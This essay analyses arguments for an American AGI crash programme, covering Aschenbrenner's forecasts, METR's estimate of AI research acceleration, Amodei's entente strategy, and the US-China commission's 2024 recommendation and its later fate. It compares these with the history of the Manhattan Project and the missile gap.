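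So it matters whether China's acceleration depends on America's. If the Chinese government would mobilise anyway, *r* will happen regardless and the United States loses by standing still. If China would mobilise only because the Americans had, racing destroys the margin it was meant to create. Aschenbrenner's own account points mostly to the second case. He thinks leaps in American AI, soaring revenues and trillion-dollar computing clusters will alert Beijing, and he expects the same signs to alert Washington. Companies would produce many of those signs without any government project, which slightly helps his argument. But China would notice a merger of the leading laboratories and an appropriation of trillions far more easily than anyone could have noticed a letter to Roosevelt.

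His security proposals hold up much better under this analysis. Locking down a laboratory slows it slightly but slows a thief far more. He argues that America would do better at 90 percent of full speed with its secrets intact than at full speed with everything stolen. In the terms above, security reduces *r* far more than *s*. Export controls work the same way, at least until China learns to make the chips itself. Anyone who accepts that a lead is useful for safety has good reason to support these measures, but no particular reason to support a crash programme.

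For a lead to improve safety, the leader also has to know it exists and use it to slow down. In 1949 the American estimate of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb was wrong by about four years. A government that doubted its intelligence reports would be slow to pause, especially if it believed that a few months could decide the outcome. Aschenbrenner anticipates this problem. He imagines officials weighing a three-month delay for safety just as a report arrives that China has stolen the model weights. He claims only that start-ups would choose worse than the government.

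The lead needed to allow for caution depends on how much caution slows development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety work on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". If that is right, ordinary precautions require hardly any lead, and the case for a large one rests on the long pauses that Aschenbrenner has in mind for the intelligence explosion.

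### The forecasts at the end of 2026

The essay's predictions about the technology have held up well. Aschenbrenner expected AI to outdo people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and it has. He also expected automated research to speed up progress, and evidence from inside a leading company now supports this.

Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a combined index of many benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimate of 1.9 times drops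 to 1.4 when the team includes other developers' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

A doubling is far less than a decade's progress in a year, but it is the mechanism Aschenbrenner described, and it has appeared before his date for AGI. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the result several months ahead of the timeline in "AI 2027", a widely read scenario of runaway AI research. METR adds in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that models from July may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

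The political forecast has been less accurate so far. Aschenbrenner thought that everyone in Washington would be considering an AGI Manhattan Project around 2026 or 2027, and that the project would be under way between late 2026 and 2028. As of December 2026, there is no single government project. The leading laboratories are still competing private companies, and Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public at a target valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would be an odd step for a company about to merge into a national project. But his window has two years left, and he always said the government would act late.

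Private investors have meanwhile pledged money on a scale that Leopold Aschenbrenner thought would take a national effort. He calculated that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost 0.4 percent of national output at their peak, which would now be about $100 billion a year. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that this is roughly the annual investment pledged to Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI and its partners. If companies can raise such sums, the case for a state project has to rest on security and command.

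Aschenbrenner's prediction about theft is the hardest to score. The 24 months ran out in June 2026, but a successful theft might never become public. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how such a project might work, says that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory, but that is a judgement, and it does not show that the crucial methods got out. Companies have become more guarded about what they publish, though keeping information out of a report is much easier than keeping it from spies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes its reason, which was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

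### Amodei's coalition without a Manhattan Project

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a way for democracies to win without a state project. The essay is mainly about the good that AI could do in medicine and poor countries. Amodei is less hopeful about politics. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, and worries that it will make propaganda and surveillance much more effective.

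Amodei's "current guess" is an "entente strategy", a name he borrows from a then-forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. It would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would then use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. What he calls the carrot is a share in AI's benefits for any country that supported the strategy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated and eventually be better off accepting the same offer. Like Aschenbrenner, he compares the offer to Atoms for Peace.

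The two men want similar outcomes, and both would withhold chips from China to get them. But Amodei would leave the laboratories in private hands and asks only for close cooperation between companies and democratic governments. He also expects less from automated research. He writes in a footnote that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because factors other than intelligence will limit progress. Two years later, METR found acceleration from automated research at his company, Anthropic.

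If Amodei is right about those limits, a lead would be worth less than Aschenbrenner thinks, and a coalition could stay looser. The lead would also be harder to keep. Amodei hopes that the democracies might turn a temporary advantage into an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. Yet he has just listed the optimism of 1991, and the belief that trade would liberalise China, among the hopes that were disappointed. He doesn't explain why China would accept permanent military inferiority this time, though he says the plan will be very difficult to carry out.

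He also doesn't argue that a lead would make AI safer. His essay describes a world in which everything goes right with AI, so he assumes the winner can control the technology. The physicist Max Tegmark considers this a serious omission. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security, whatever one thinks of China.

Amodei has a commercial interest in the plan, because Anthropic would gain from rapid scaling and from restrictions on Chinese competitors. Anthropic has since made it company policy that democracies must lead in AI.

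### Washington and the fund

*America's Superintelligence Project* credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, after people in Silicon Valley had discussed it among themselves for years. Its notes link to Ivanka Trump's post about his essay. In November 2024, five months after the essay appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The timing suggests that the essay influenced the commission but does not prove it, since fear of Chinese AI was common in Washington long before 2024.

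In July 2024, a month after publishing, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund called Situational Awareness. Faber (2026), in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, describes its main bet as being that more powerful AI would need vastly more chips, memory, data centres and electricity. The fund returned more than 1,000 percent. In July 2026 semiconductor shares fell, its lenders demanded cash, and it had to sell its leveraged stock holdings at a discount to Citadel, a much larger fund. Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, reports that its assets dropped from $45 billion to about $10 billion. By November, according to Hedgeweek, Aschenbrenner was talking to banks about borrowing again, and the fund still held an estimated $5 billion of Anthropic.

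Aschenbrenner has a clear conflict of interest. He told the government to spend trillions on chips and power, then invested in companies that would receive the money, so persuading officials could benefit his fund. But he also recommends a project that would merge the laboratories, confine their researchers and keep the most valuable uses of AI for the state, which could easily reduce the value of a stake in Anthropic. He also risked the fund on his forecasts, which suggests he believes them.

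The crash is weak evidence against those forecasts because the fund had reportedly borrowed up to four times its capital. A fund with that much debt can lose nearly everything in a month even if its forecasts for the decade are right.

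## The US-China commission's recommendation, November 2024

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, called for a government AGI project of the kind that Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted. The project is the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*.

### A commission that can only advise

Congress created the commission in October 2000, around the time it was debating permanent normal trade relations with China and Chinese membership of the World Trade Organization. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, an interview with two commissioners, Michael Kuiken says that Congress approved closer trade but wanted someone to watch both China and the executive branch. The commission holds about six hearings a year, reports on how economic ties with China affect American security, and recommends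 laws and administrative action. It can't fund its proposals or give orders to a department, and lawmakers can ignore its recommendations.

The Republican and Democratic leaders in the House and the Senate each choose three of the commission's twelve members. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, appointed Kuiken, who had been his national security adviser. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, appointed Leland Miller, who co-founded a company that tracks the Chinese economy.

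All twelve members voted for the 2024 report, so the AGI proposal had support from both parties. But they voted on the report as a whole, which also covered Taiwan, the Middle East and unsafe consumer goods, so the vote doesn't show that each member had studied AGI or thought it the most urgent item.

Some of the commission's ideas advance far in Congress. Kuiken cites the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology, which had not passed when he spoke. He says that people in Congress deal with the "alligators closest to the boat" while the commission looks for problems further off. That role made AGI a natural subject for the commission.

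### What the commissioners asked for

The commissioners want Congress to set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" whose purpose is to reach AGI first. By their definition, an AGI system is "as good as or better than" people in every area of thought, and would also outdo "the sharpest human minds" at any task.

The commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", along with money for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". It also recommended that Congress direct the defence secretary to give a "DX Rating" to items in the AI supply chain, "to ensure this project receives national priority".

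Multiyear authority matters because Congress normally provides money one year at a time, and a company is more likely to build a data centre for the government if it has a contract that lasts several years.

The DX rating belongs to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of federal rules that determines whose orders a company fills first. A DO rating puts an order ahead of all unrated orders, including ordinary commercial ones. A DX rating, which the Pentagon keeps for a few programmes of the highest priority, puts it ahead of DO orders as well. A company generally has to accept a rated order for something it normally sells, delay other customers' orders if it can't otherwise deliver on time, and pass the rating on to its suppliers.

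Suppose a factory can make 1,000 advanced chips a month. It has promised 700 to a cloud company and 300, under a DO rating, to a firm that builds radars. Then a DX order arrives for 800 chips, due the same month. The factory has to make those 800 first, send the remaining 200 to the radar firm and tell the cloud company to wait. Leslie Groves obtained the same kind of power in September 1942, when he was authorized to put the top wartime rating, AAA, on the bomb project's orders.

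A rating moves a customer up the queue but does not increase the supply of chips. It works best when few customers have it. The commissioners wanted a DX rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", which could cover much of what the most advanced chip factories make. If several AI companies all held DX orders, the rating would not settle which of them came first, and everyone else would face delays, including weapons programmes with DO ratings.

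The rest of the proposal gives little detail for a plan named after the Manhattan Project. It sets no budget, as Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* points out, and it names no director, site or deadline. Kuiken later explained that the commissioners had left the details to the executive branch.

The most important omission is security. Aschenbrenner wanted the state involved mainly because he thought only a government could stop Chinese spies from stealing the laboratories' work. The commissioners' two actions would speed up American companies but do nothing to protect what they build. The commissioners also recommended better enforcement of export controls, which would slow China down, but controls on chips don't stop anyone from copying a method or a finished model.

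### The commissioners' reasons

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, argued publicly for the recommendation on the day it was released. "China is racing towards AGI," he told Reuters. "It's critical that we take them extremely seriously." He also warned that the balance of power could shift, and suggested faster permits for data centres as one way for government and companies to work together. OpenAI had asked for more government funding of AI the week before.

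The proposal depends on the premise that a rival is pursuing AGI, which Helberg's statement supplies. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's published assessment of AI was less alarming. It found that the United States led in most of the things that matter, such as computing power, algorithms and data, although China was advancing rapidly and had found some ways around export controls. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes a passage calling the two countries "neck and neck" in critical technologies in general, not in AI specifically.

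In February 2025 Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, defended the idea in an interview with Axios (2025). Kuiken said that he had proposed it himself. He said that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to get there first. He expected the government to work through contracts with AI companies, and pointed out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also relied on contracts with industry. In the Manhattan Project, however, the Army owned the bomb plants and directed the work, which gave it much more control than a contract with OpenAI or Google normally would.

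Kuiken's main argument rested on uncertainty about China's progress. He had told his colleagues that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China is, and that they should not wait for American intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than anyone had thought. His warning sounded prescient because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just startled Washington with a cheap and capable model.

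The possibility of surprise is a good reason to watch China closely and keep up research. Intelligence agencies do misjudge rival programs, as they did with the first Soviet bomb. But that possibility isn't evidence of what China is building. A country that always assumes the worst will always find a reason to race. Chinese officials could reason the same way about the United States, and with better grounds, since an American commission had just published a call to race.

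Axios asked Kuiken about the danger that people might lose control of AGI. He acknowledged that there were risks and said the country would have to confront them along the way, but he wanted the American government to have the capability: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." This is a reason to prefer American ownership of AGI if the owner can control it, but it doesn't address the danger that neither government could.

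Schriver was asked whether a race towards AGI called for more regulation. He thought the Trump administration was not "completely allergic" to rules. He said he was not worried yet, and would be more concerned if Americans were "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". Neither man suggested a safety condition for the programme to meet before speeding up.

### Lovely's critique and a reply

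Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes about AI and geopolitics, criticized the report on the day it came out. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in its 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He had hoped to find the commission's best evidence on Chinese intentions, but found mostly summaries of how China wanted to develop an AI industry that could withstand American restrictions. He concluded that nothing in the report supported what Helberg had told Reuters, and that the short news story repeating the claim unchallenged would reach far more readers than the report. Helberg did not answer his request for comment.

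Lovely allowed that China might be rushing to build AGI, but he asked why the commissioners had left out solid evidence if they had it. He read the 2017 Chinese plan as an ordinary programme of industrial growth. Its 2030 target for the core AI industry was only slightly above one commercial forecast for the Chinese market in that year. That comparison makes his case look somewhat stronger than it is, because the plan also set a target ten times as large for related industries. Even so, neither target suggests that the planners expected a technology that would transform the world economy by 2030.

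Lovely also found mistakes that an AI specialist would have caught. The report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. GPT-3 is a language model, and ChatGPT is a chat service that OpenAI launched using a later model, GPT-3.5. The report calls OpenAI "a closed model", though it is a company. It also says that generative AI models can "transmit algorithms into text, images, audio, video, and code", which he took for a garbled paraphrase of a definition by the consultancy McKinsey.

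His most important technical objection is that the definition of AGI sets two different standards in one sentence. A system "as good as" people in every domain would meet the first, but the second requires a system better than the best human at every task, which many writers would call superintelligence. The gap could be a year or decades, and a government signing multiyear contracts for an "AGI capability" would need to know which one it was buying. The definition also provides no way to tell when the race is over.

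None of the 32 recommendations mentions AI safety, alignment or the evaluation of AI systems, another omission that drew criticism at the time. The commissioners asked federal auditors to check whether the safety certificates of consumer products and medical devices from China were reliable, but they requested no similar scrutiny of an AI system meant to outperform every human mind. They specified what they considered essential and did not include safety, though a defender could say that the executive branch would add safeguards later, as it would add the budget.

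One reader welcomed Lovely's criticism of the race but thought his case was badly flawed. The reader argued that official statements from 2017 are almost no evidence of what Chinese leaders privately intend now, because nearly everyone has changed their mind about AI since then. If China has a secret policy of racing to AGI, it probably adopted that policy recently. The reader doubted that China was racing yet but feared that an American push could lead it to start.

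The same reader dismissed the list of errors, arguing that a person can confuse ChatGPT with GPT-3 and still be right that AGI would matter enormously and might come soon. Lovely replied that it was reasonable to expect someone who knew that ChatGPT-3 didn't exist to have read a draft. The mistakes don't refute the recommendation, but they make it harder to defer to the commissioners' expertise, which is most of what a reader has to go on when a report recommends a crash programme without setting out its evidence.

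On Chinese intentions, Lovely answered that he had also cited newer sources, and that the commission's failure to find evidence of a race was fairly convincing evidence that there wasn't one. The second claim goes too far, because the public report may leave out some of what the commissioners knew. They received classified briefings and could put what they learned into a secret annex. But Kuiken's account of how he proposed the programme suggests that he wasn't relying on secret proof. He asked his colleagues to assume that China might be ahead, since the intelligence agencies might not know.

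The commissioners hold themselves to a higher standard of evidence in other matters. Miller told ChinaTalk that staff often push back on members by saying, "No, I don't think you can base that on evidence." Helberg made his claim to a reporter, so it did not have to go through that check. Lovely feared a repeat of the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead that helped justify an American build-up and turned out not to exist.

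### What became of the proposal

Congress has not created the programme. When Axios spoke to the commissioners in February 2025, they were still presenting the report to lawmakers and officials, and Congress was busy with a large tax and spending bill. The bill passed that July without setting up an AGI project, though it did adopt part of the commission's second recommendation by ending duty-free entry, from 2027, for commercial parcels worth under $800.

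The public text of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) contains no AGI programme. It instead proposes "Quantum First", a national goal of gaining a US advantage in quantum computing by 2030 in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. The proposal also includes a new software institute, and it specifies the race much better than the AGI recommendation did. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with the quantum proposal.

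The reasoning had not changed much, though. For the quantum goal, the commissioners openly presume that China "is actively racing" to build machines that could break current encryption, and that it is probably hiding its most advanced work. This wording at least makes clear that the claim is an assumption, but the presumed secrecy makes it very hard to disprove, because outsiders can't distinguish hidden work from no work.

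In its 2025 recommendations on AI, the commission shifted from speeding up America to slowing down China. It called for technology that tracks exported chips and a rule that would let China rent time on certain powerful chips through the cloud but not buy them. A government can cut off access to a rented chip if it discovers that an army is using it, but cannot easily do so after the chip is sold.

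A classified recommendation leaves some doubt about whether the commissioners dropped the AGI programme. Recommendation 8 concerns competition with China in advanced technology, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Recommendations* page ranks it second among that year's most important recommendations. It could be a revised AGI programme or something unrelated.

In March 2026 the commission published a paper by one of its analysts that undercuts the original proposal. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI, including its faults, and contrasts it with what Chinese documents call general AI. The Chinese term means broadly capable systems, and the policy behind it aims to raise productivity and develop models tailored to particular industries. English translators often translate the term as "artificial general intelligence", which can make an industrial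 policy look like an attempt to build AGI.

Luong argues that China expects to lead "not through a single breakthrough model but through ubiquitous adoption and iteration". Chinese laboratories give their models away, factories and robots use them, and the data from that use improves the next models. She leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or has settled for it because of a chip shortage. Either way, an American crash programme to build one supreme system would not counter it. Export controls would only partly counter it, because they restrict the chips for training large models but not the data that Chinese factories produce.

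A commission report in August 2026 also focused on data. Kuiken, who had proposed the AGI programme, now said that a national data strategy was the most important recommendation, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), the Chinese news site 观察者网's account of a Reuters story. The commissioners argued that American AI companies had nearly used up the open internet, while China was collecting industrial data that nobody could scrape from websites. Kuiken had led a delegation to China the month before, the commission's first visit in seven years, and complained that his hosts would not arrange many of the meetings he wanted.

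The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November. One chapter covers data, and another covers China's attempt to control every layer of AI from chips to finished models. The report makes 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises those on AI, which do not include an AGI programme. The commissioners want independent security assessments and time-limited permits for Chinese open models in critical infrastructure and other sensitive uses. They also want clearer disclosure of where a model comes from.

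They also want companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales won't take manufacturing capacity that American AI needs. This is the closest remaining equivalent of the DX rating, since it also gives American AI priority for chips. But it gives that priority only over Chinese customers, not over other American buyers.

The commissioners still think the United States is well ahead in computing power. *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) quotes their finding that China's shortfall is "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls". If the controls are working, the case for more controls is stronger than the case for a crash programme.

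The commission studies different subjects each year, so the absence of the AGI programme from later reports is not a retraction. But the commission does repeat itself when it wants to. In its 2025 list, it returned to the screening of foreign investment and noted that it had raised the subject in 2017 and 2023. A change of leadership doesn't explain the absence either, since Schriver and Kuiken, who defended the AGI programme in 2025, were chair and vice chair for the 2026 report.

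Money may be part of the explanation. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI facilities and equipment in 2025. The 2024 proposal offered such companies public funds and higher priority for parts, but by 2026 they hardly needed the funds. It did not offer the security and public control that might have justified a state project even when companies had enough money.

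Two days after the 2026 report, a joint investigation by two House committees raised similar concerns. It found that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely because they are cheap and nearly as good as the best (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The recommendations start with building an American alternative, followed by tracking which models are in use and punishing companies that extract capabilities from American models. An AGI programme does not appear in any of the headings. The chairmen also chose a different precedent, the Chinese company Huawei. Its telephone equipment spread through rural America because it was affordable and worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

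## How safety advocates read the nuclear history

Garrison Lovely's 2024 article warning of another missile gap linked to Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), an essay that makes the comparison at length. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on threats to human survival, argues that well-meaning American experts twice joined a crash weapons programme because they mistakenly believed a totalitarian enemy was running one too.

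The first programme was the Manhattan Project, and Belfield's main example is Leo Szilard. The second was the American rush after Sputnik to build intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads. His example there is Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War but was then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. Both men dreaded nuclear weapons. Szilard kept his idea of a chain reaction secret for six years, and Ellsberg wrote a school essay against such weapons in 1944. Both later worked on them because they feared a rival.

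Belfield worried that people in AI safety, despite their dislike of races, might likewise become convinced of an "AGI gap" and lend their expertise to an American sprint costing about $84 billion a year. If the rival turned out not to be sprinting, they would only have made a dangerous technology arrive sooner. He found Ellsberg's memories of RAND uncomfortably familiar. The analysts worked seventy-hour weeks and thought they understood the danger better than the generals or the president did. Ellsberg and a colleague, both in their twenties, didn't join the generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. Belfield had heard people worried about AI say the same about their own pensions.

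He therefore wants experts to be "highly confident" that a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint. He also tells them to be wary when someone cites secret evidence of a race, and to remember that no sprint can succeed without them. Later in 2022, Katja Grace linked to the essay in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which urged the AI safety community to seriously consider slowing down.

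### Germany's choice in 1942

Belfield writes that Hitler decided against a bomb programme in June 1942. The historian Mark Walker dates the decision to the previous winter and attributes it to the German army's weapons office. After the invasion of the Soviet Union had stalled and the United States had entered the war, the office asked its physicists for the first time when they could deliver nuclear weapons. They answered that a bomb was possible in principle but would take enormous resources and could not be built soon. The office concluded that the research would not affect the outcome of the war. It kept the work at laboratory scale and handed it to a civilian council, as Walker also recounts in his book *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*.

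Germany could have pursued a bomb instead of rockets. PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb* compares German spending on rockets to American spending on the Manhattan Project. That comparison weakens Belfield's explanation that shortages of materials and labour ruled out a bomb, though a country fighting on several fronts could hardly have afforded both programmes.

The physicists carried on with modest funding. Werner Heisenberg, the best known of them, won the support of the armaments minister, Albert Speer, partly by arguing that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. He was right, but the race argument got him only a small programme. By 1945 his colleagues had enriched small samples of uranium and had nearly built a working reactor. A separate group tested some kind of nuclear device in the last months of the war. It would have been far weaker than the American bombs and may not have produced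 any nuclear reactions.

PBS also rejects the story that Walther Bothe's faulty measurement of graphite misled the Germans. It says they chose heavy water because a plant in occupied Norway could supply enough of it fairly cheaply. If so, Enrico Fermi's silence about his own graphite measurement hurt the German project much less than Leopold Aschenbrenner supposed when he used the story to argue for secrecy.

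### What the Allies learned, and when

In 1942, nobody in Washington knew how far the German bomb programme had progressed. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, Germany had some of the best physicists in the world, and many of their former colleagues thought it might be two years ahead. American scientists tried to find out more through their contacts in Europe, with little success. In the summer of 1943, the government put Leslie Groves in charge of all atomic intelligence, according to *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a study of American efforts to track the German and Soviet programmes. That August, the committee overseeing the bomb project still thought that Germany might finish first and that the United States might have to absorb "the first punishing blows".

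Groves relied mainly on the Alsos Mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe. In Italy, two physicists told the team that a German bomb would take at least a decade. In Paris, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory German scientists had used, said they had made little progress. The best evidence came from papers the team found in Strasbourg in November 1944. Samuel Goudsmit, its chief scientist, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. He recalled that the discovery came eight months before the first American test, as quoted in Quinn (2014), *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

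Britain may have known much earlier that Germany had decided to give up on a bomb. In *The Griffin* (1986), Arnold Kramish says that Paul Rosbaud, a British spy, reported the decision. *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, the abstract of a talk to physicists, describes the claim as thinly documented. If it is true, somebody on the Allied side knew of the decision before the Manhattan Project had built most of its factories.

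Groves wanted more proof than had been found in Strasbourg. Germany had taken about 1,200 tons of uranium ore from Belgium in 1940, and he told the Army's chief of staff that he could not rule out a German bomb while the ore was missing. His men found most of it in a salt mine in April 1945. The Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014) shows that by then the mission had a second purpose, to keep German scientists and materials out of Soviet hands. In March, when Groves still could not rule out a German bomb, 612 American bombers had destroyed a uranium works north of Berlin at his request because Soviet troops were going to reach it first.

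### Rotblat leaves and the others stay

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the Manhattan Project to prevent a Nazi victory. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. By the end of the year he was sure the Germans had abandoned their project, and he asked to leave. The laboratory's intelligence chief produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented. The chief admitted the file was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, and Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

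Rotblat was the only scientist to resign for this reason. In *Rotblat Account*, a passage from his 1985 memoir, he lists the reasons others gave him for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how their work would be used.

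Officials had their own reasons to continue the project. In *"Always" the target?* (1995), Arjun Makhijani, who runs an energy research institute, argues that fear of Germany started the project but that by late 1944 its own momentum kept it going. It had taken scarce labour and materials from other war work, and Congress would want to know why. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, joked that if the bomb worked there would be no investigation, and that if it failed Congress would investigate nothing else. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt of "relentless investigation and criticism" if the project failed. He soon became Truman's secretary of state and pressed for using the bomb quickly and without warning.

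Makhijani also found that planners had been considering Japan as a target for longer than the scientists knew. On 5 May 1943 the project's policy committee discussed where to drop the first bomb and favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. It reasoned that the Japanese would be less able than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, was amazed when Makhijani told him about the discussion half a century later. The discussion was early and speculative, and the committee didn't settle on a target that day. But its plans for using the bomb had already begun to diverge from the reason for building it, and the people building it didn't yet know.

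### The scientists' forecasts of 1945

After Germany surrendered, some of the project's scientists in Chicago tried to reopen the question. On 11 June 1945 a seven-member committee, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government a secret report. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German progress until the last day of the European war. Goudsmit had read the Strasbourg papers seven months before the report, so either the news had not reached the Chicago scientists or it had not reassured them.

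Franck and colleagues argued that the United States could not keep its lead, because scientists everywhere understood the basic physics and the Soviet Union was bound to find uranium on its territory. They expected other countries to overcome the American head start in three or four years. The Soviet test came four years later, so their forecast was much better than the intelligence agencies' estimate of 1953. They also argued that a larger stockpile would not bring safety, because a weaker enemy who feared being outgunned might be tempted to strike first.

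The Franck Report proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before the United States decided whether to use it on Japan. It argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust that any agreement on control would need.

They then argued that readers who thought no agreement was possible had even more reason to avoid revealing the bomb. Other countries would race harder once they knew that it worked, so a government that expected a race should delay the start and use the time to extend its lead. People who want to win a race seldom make this argument, although it follows from their premises. It applies to any technology whose first success shows everyone else that it can work.

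Szilard followed with a petition to President Truman, dated 17 July, the day after the first test. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he and 69 colleagues wrote that the danger of an atomic attack on the United States had ended with Germany's defeat. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, but they did not demand that the work stop. Belfield says that Byrnes kept the petition from reaching Truman. Project officials later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and noted when each had left the project.

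### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. In November a panel of experts gave Eisenhower the secret Gaither Report, which warned that the United States was falling dangerously behind in missiles. By the summer of 1958, as Ellsberg recalls, the Air Force and the CIA thought that the Soviet Union could have several hundred ICBMs as early as 1959 with a crash effort, and would almost certainly have them by 1960 or 1961. They expected thousands later in the decade. A few hundred would have been enough to frighten RAND, because a surprise attack with that many might destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the country unable to hit back.

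The estimates fell as the predicted missiles failed to appear, but they remained too high. In 1960 the agencies published forecasts of how many missiles the Soviet Union would have by the middle of 1961. According to notes the CIA prepared in May 1961, its own forecast was 150, the Air Force's was 200, and the Army and Navy's was 50. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, had the highest forecast, and the services that competed with it for money had the lowest. Analysts who searched for launch sites early in 1960 had found only one in operation, the test range at Tyuratam.

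Satellite photographs settled the argument. Corona, the first successful American spy satellite, returned film from orbit in August 1960, and later flights covered the areas where the missing missiles might have been. The September 1961 estimate, which appears as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. Ellsberg remembers a lower count of four Soviet missiles, all at one site, against about forty American ones. By either count, the Soviets had no lead. The analysts had been roughly right about medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States.

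Ellsberg also took the number as evidence about Soviet intentions. The Soviet Union had had about three years to build a force able to disarm the United States, and had not tried. He concluded that its leaders could not be pursuing world conquest in the way he and his colleagues had assumed. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had helped to mislead them by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He wanted the influence of a large arsenal without paying for one, and his bluff encouraged the Americans to build one themselves.

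John F. Kennedy had used the gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential campaign. Belfield says it is still unclear whether he believed in it. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. Bird writes in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA booklet on the episode, that Kennedy received estimates later that year showing that the gap was a myth. The United States continued its build-up anyway and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

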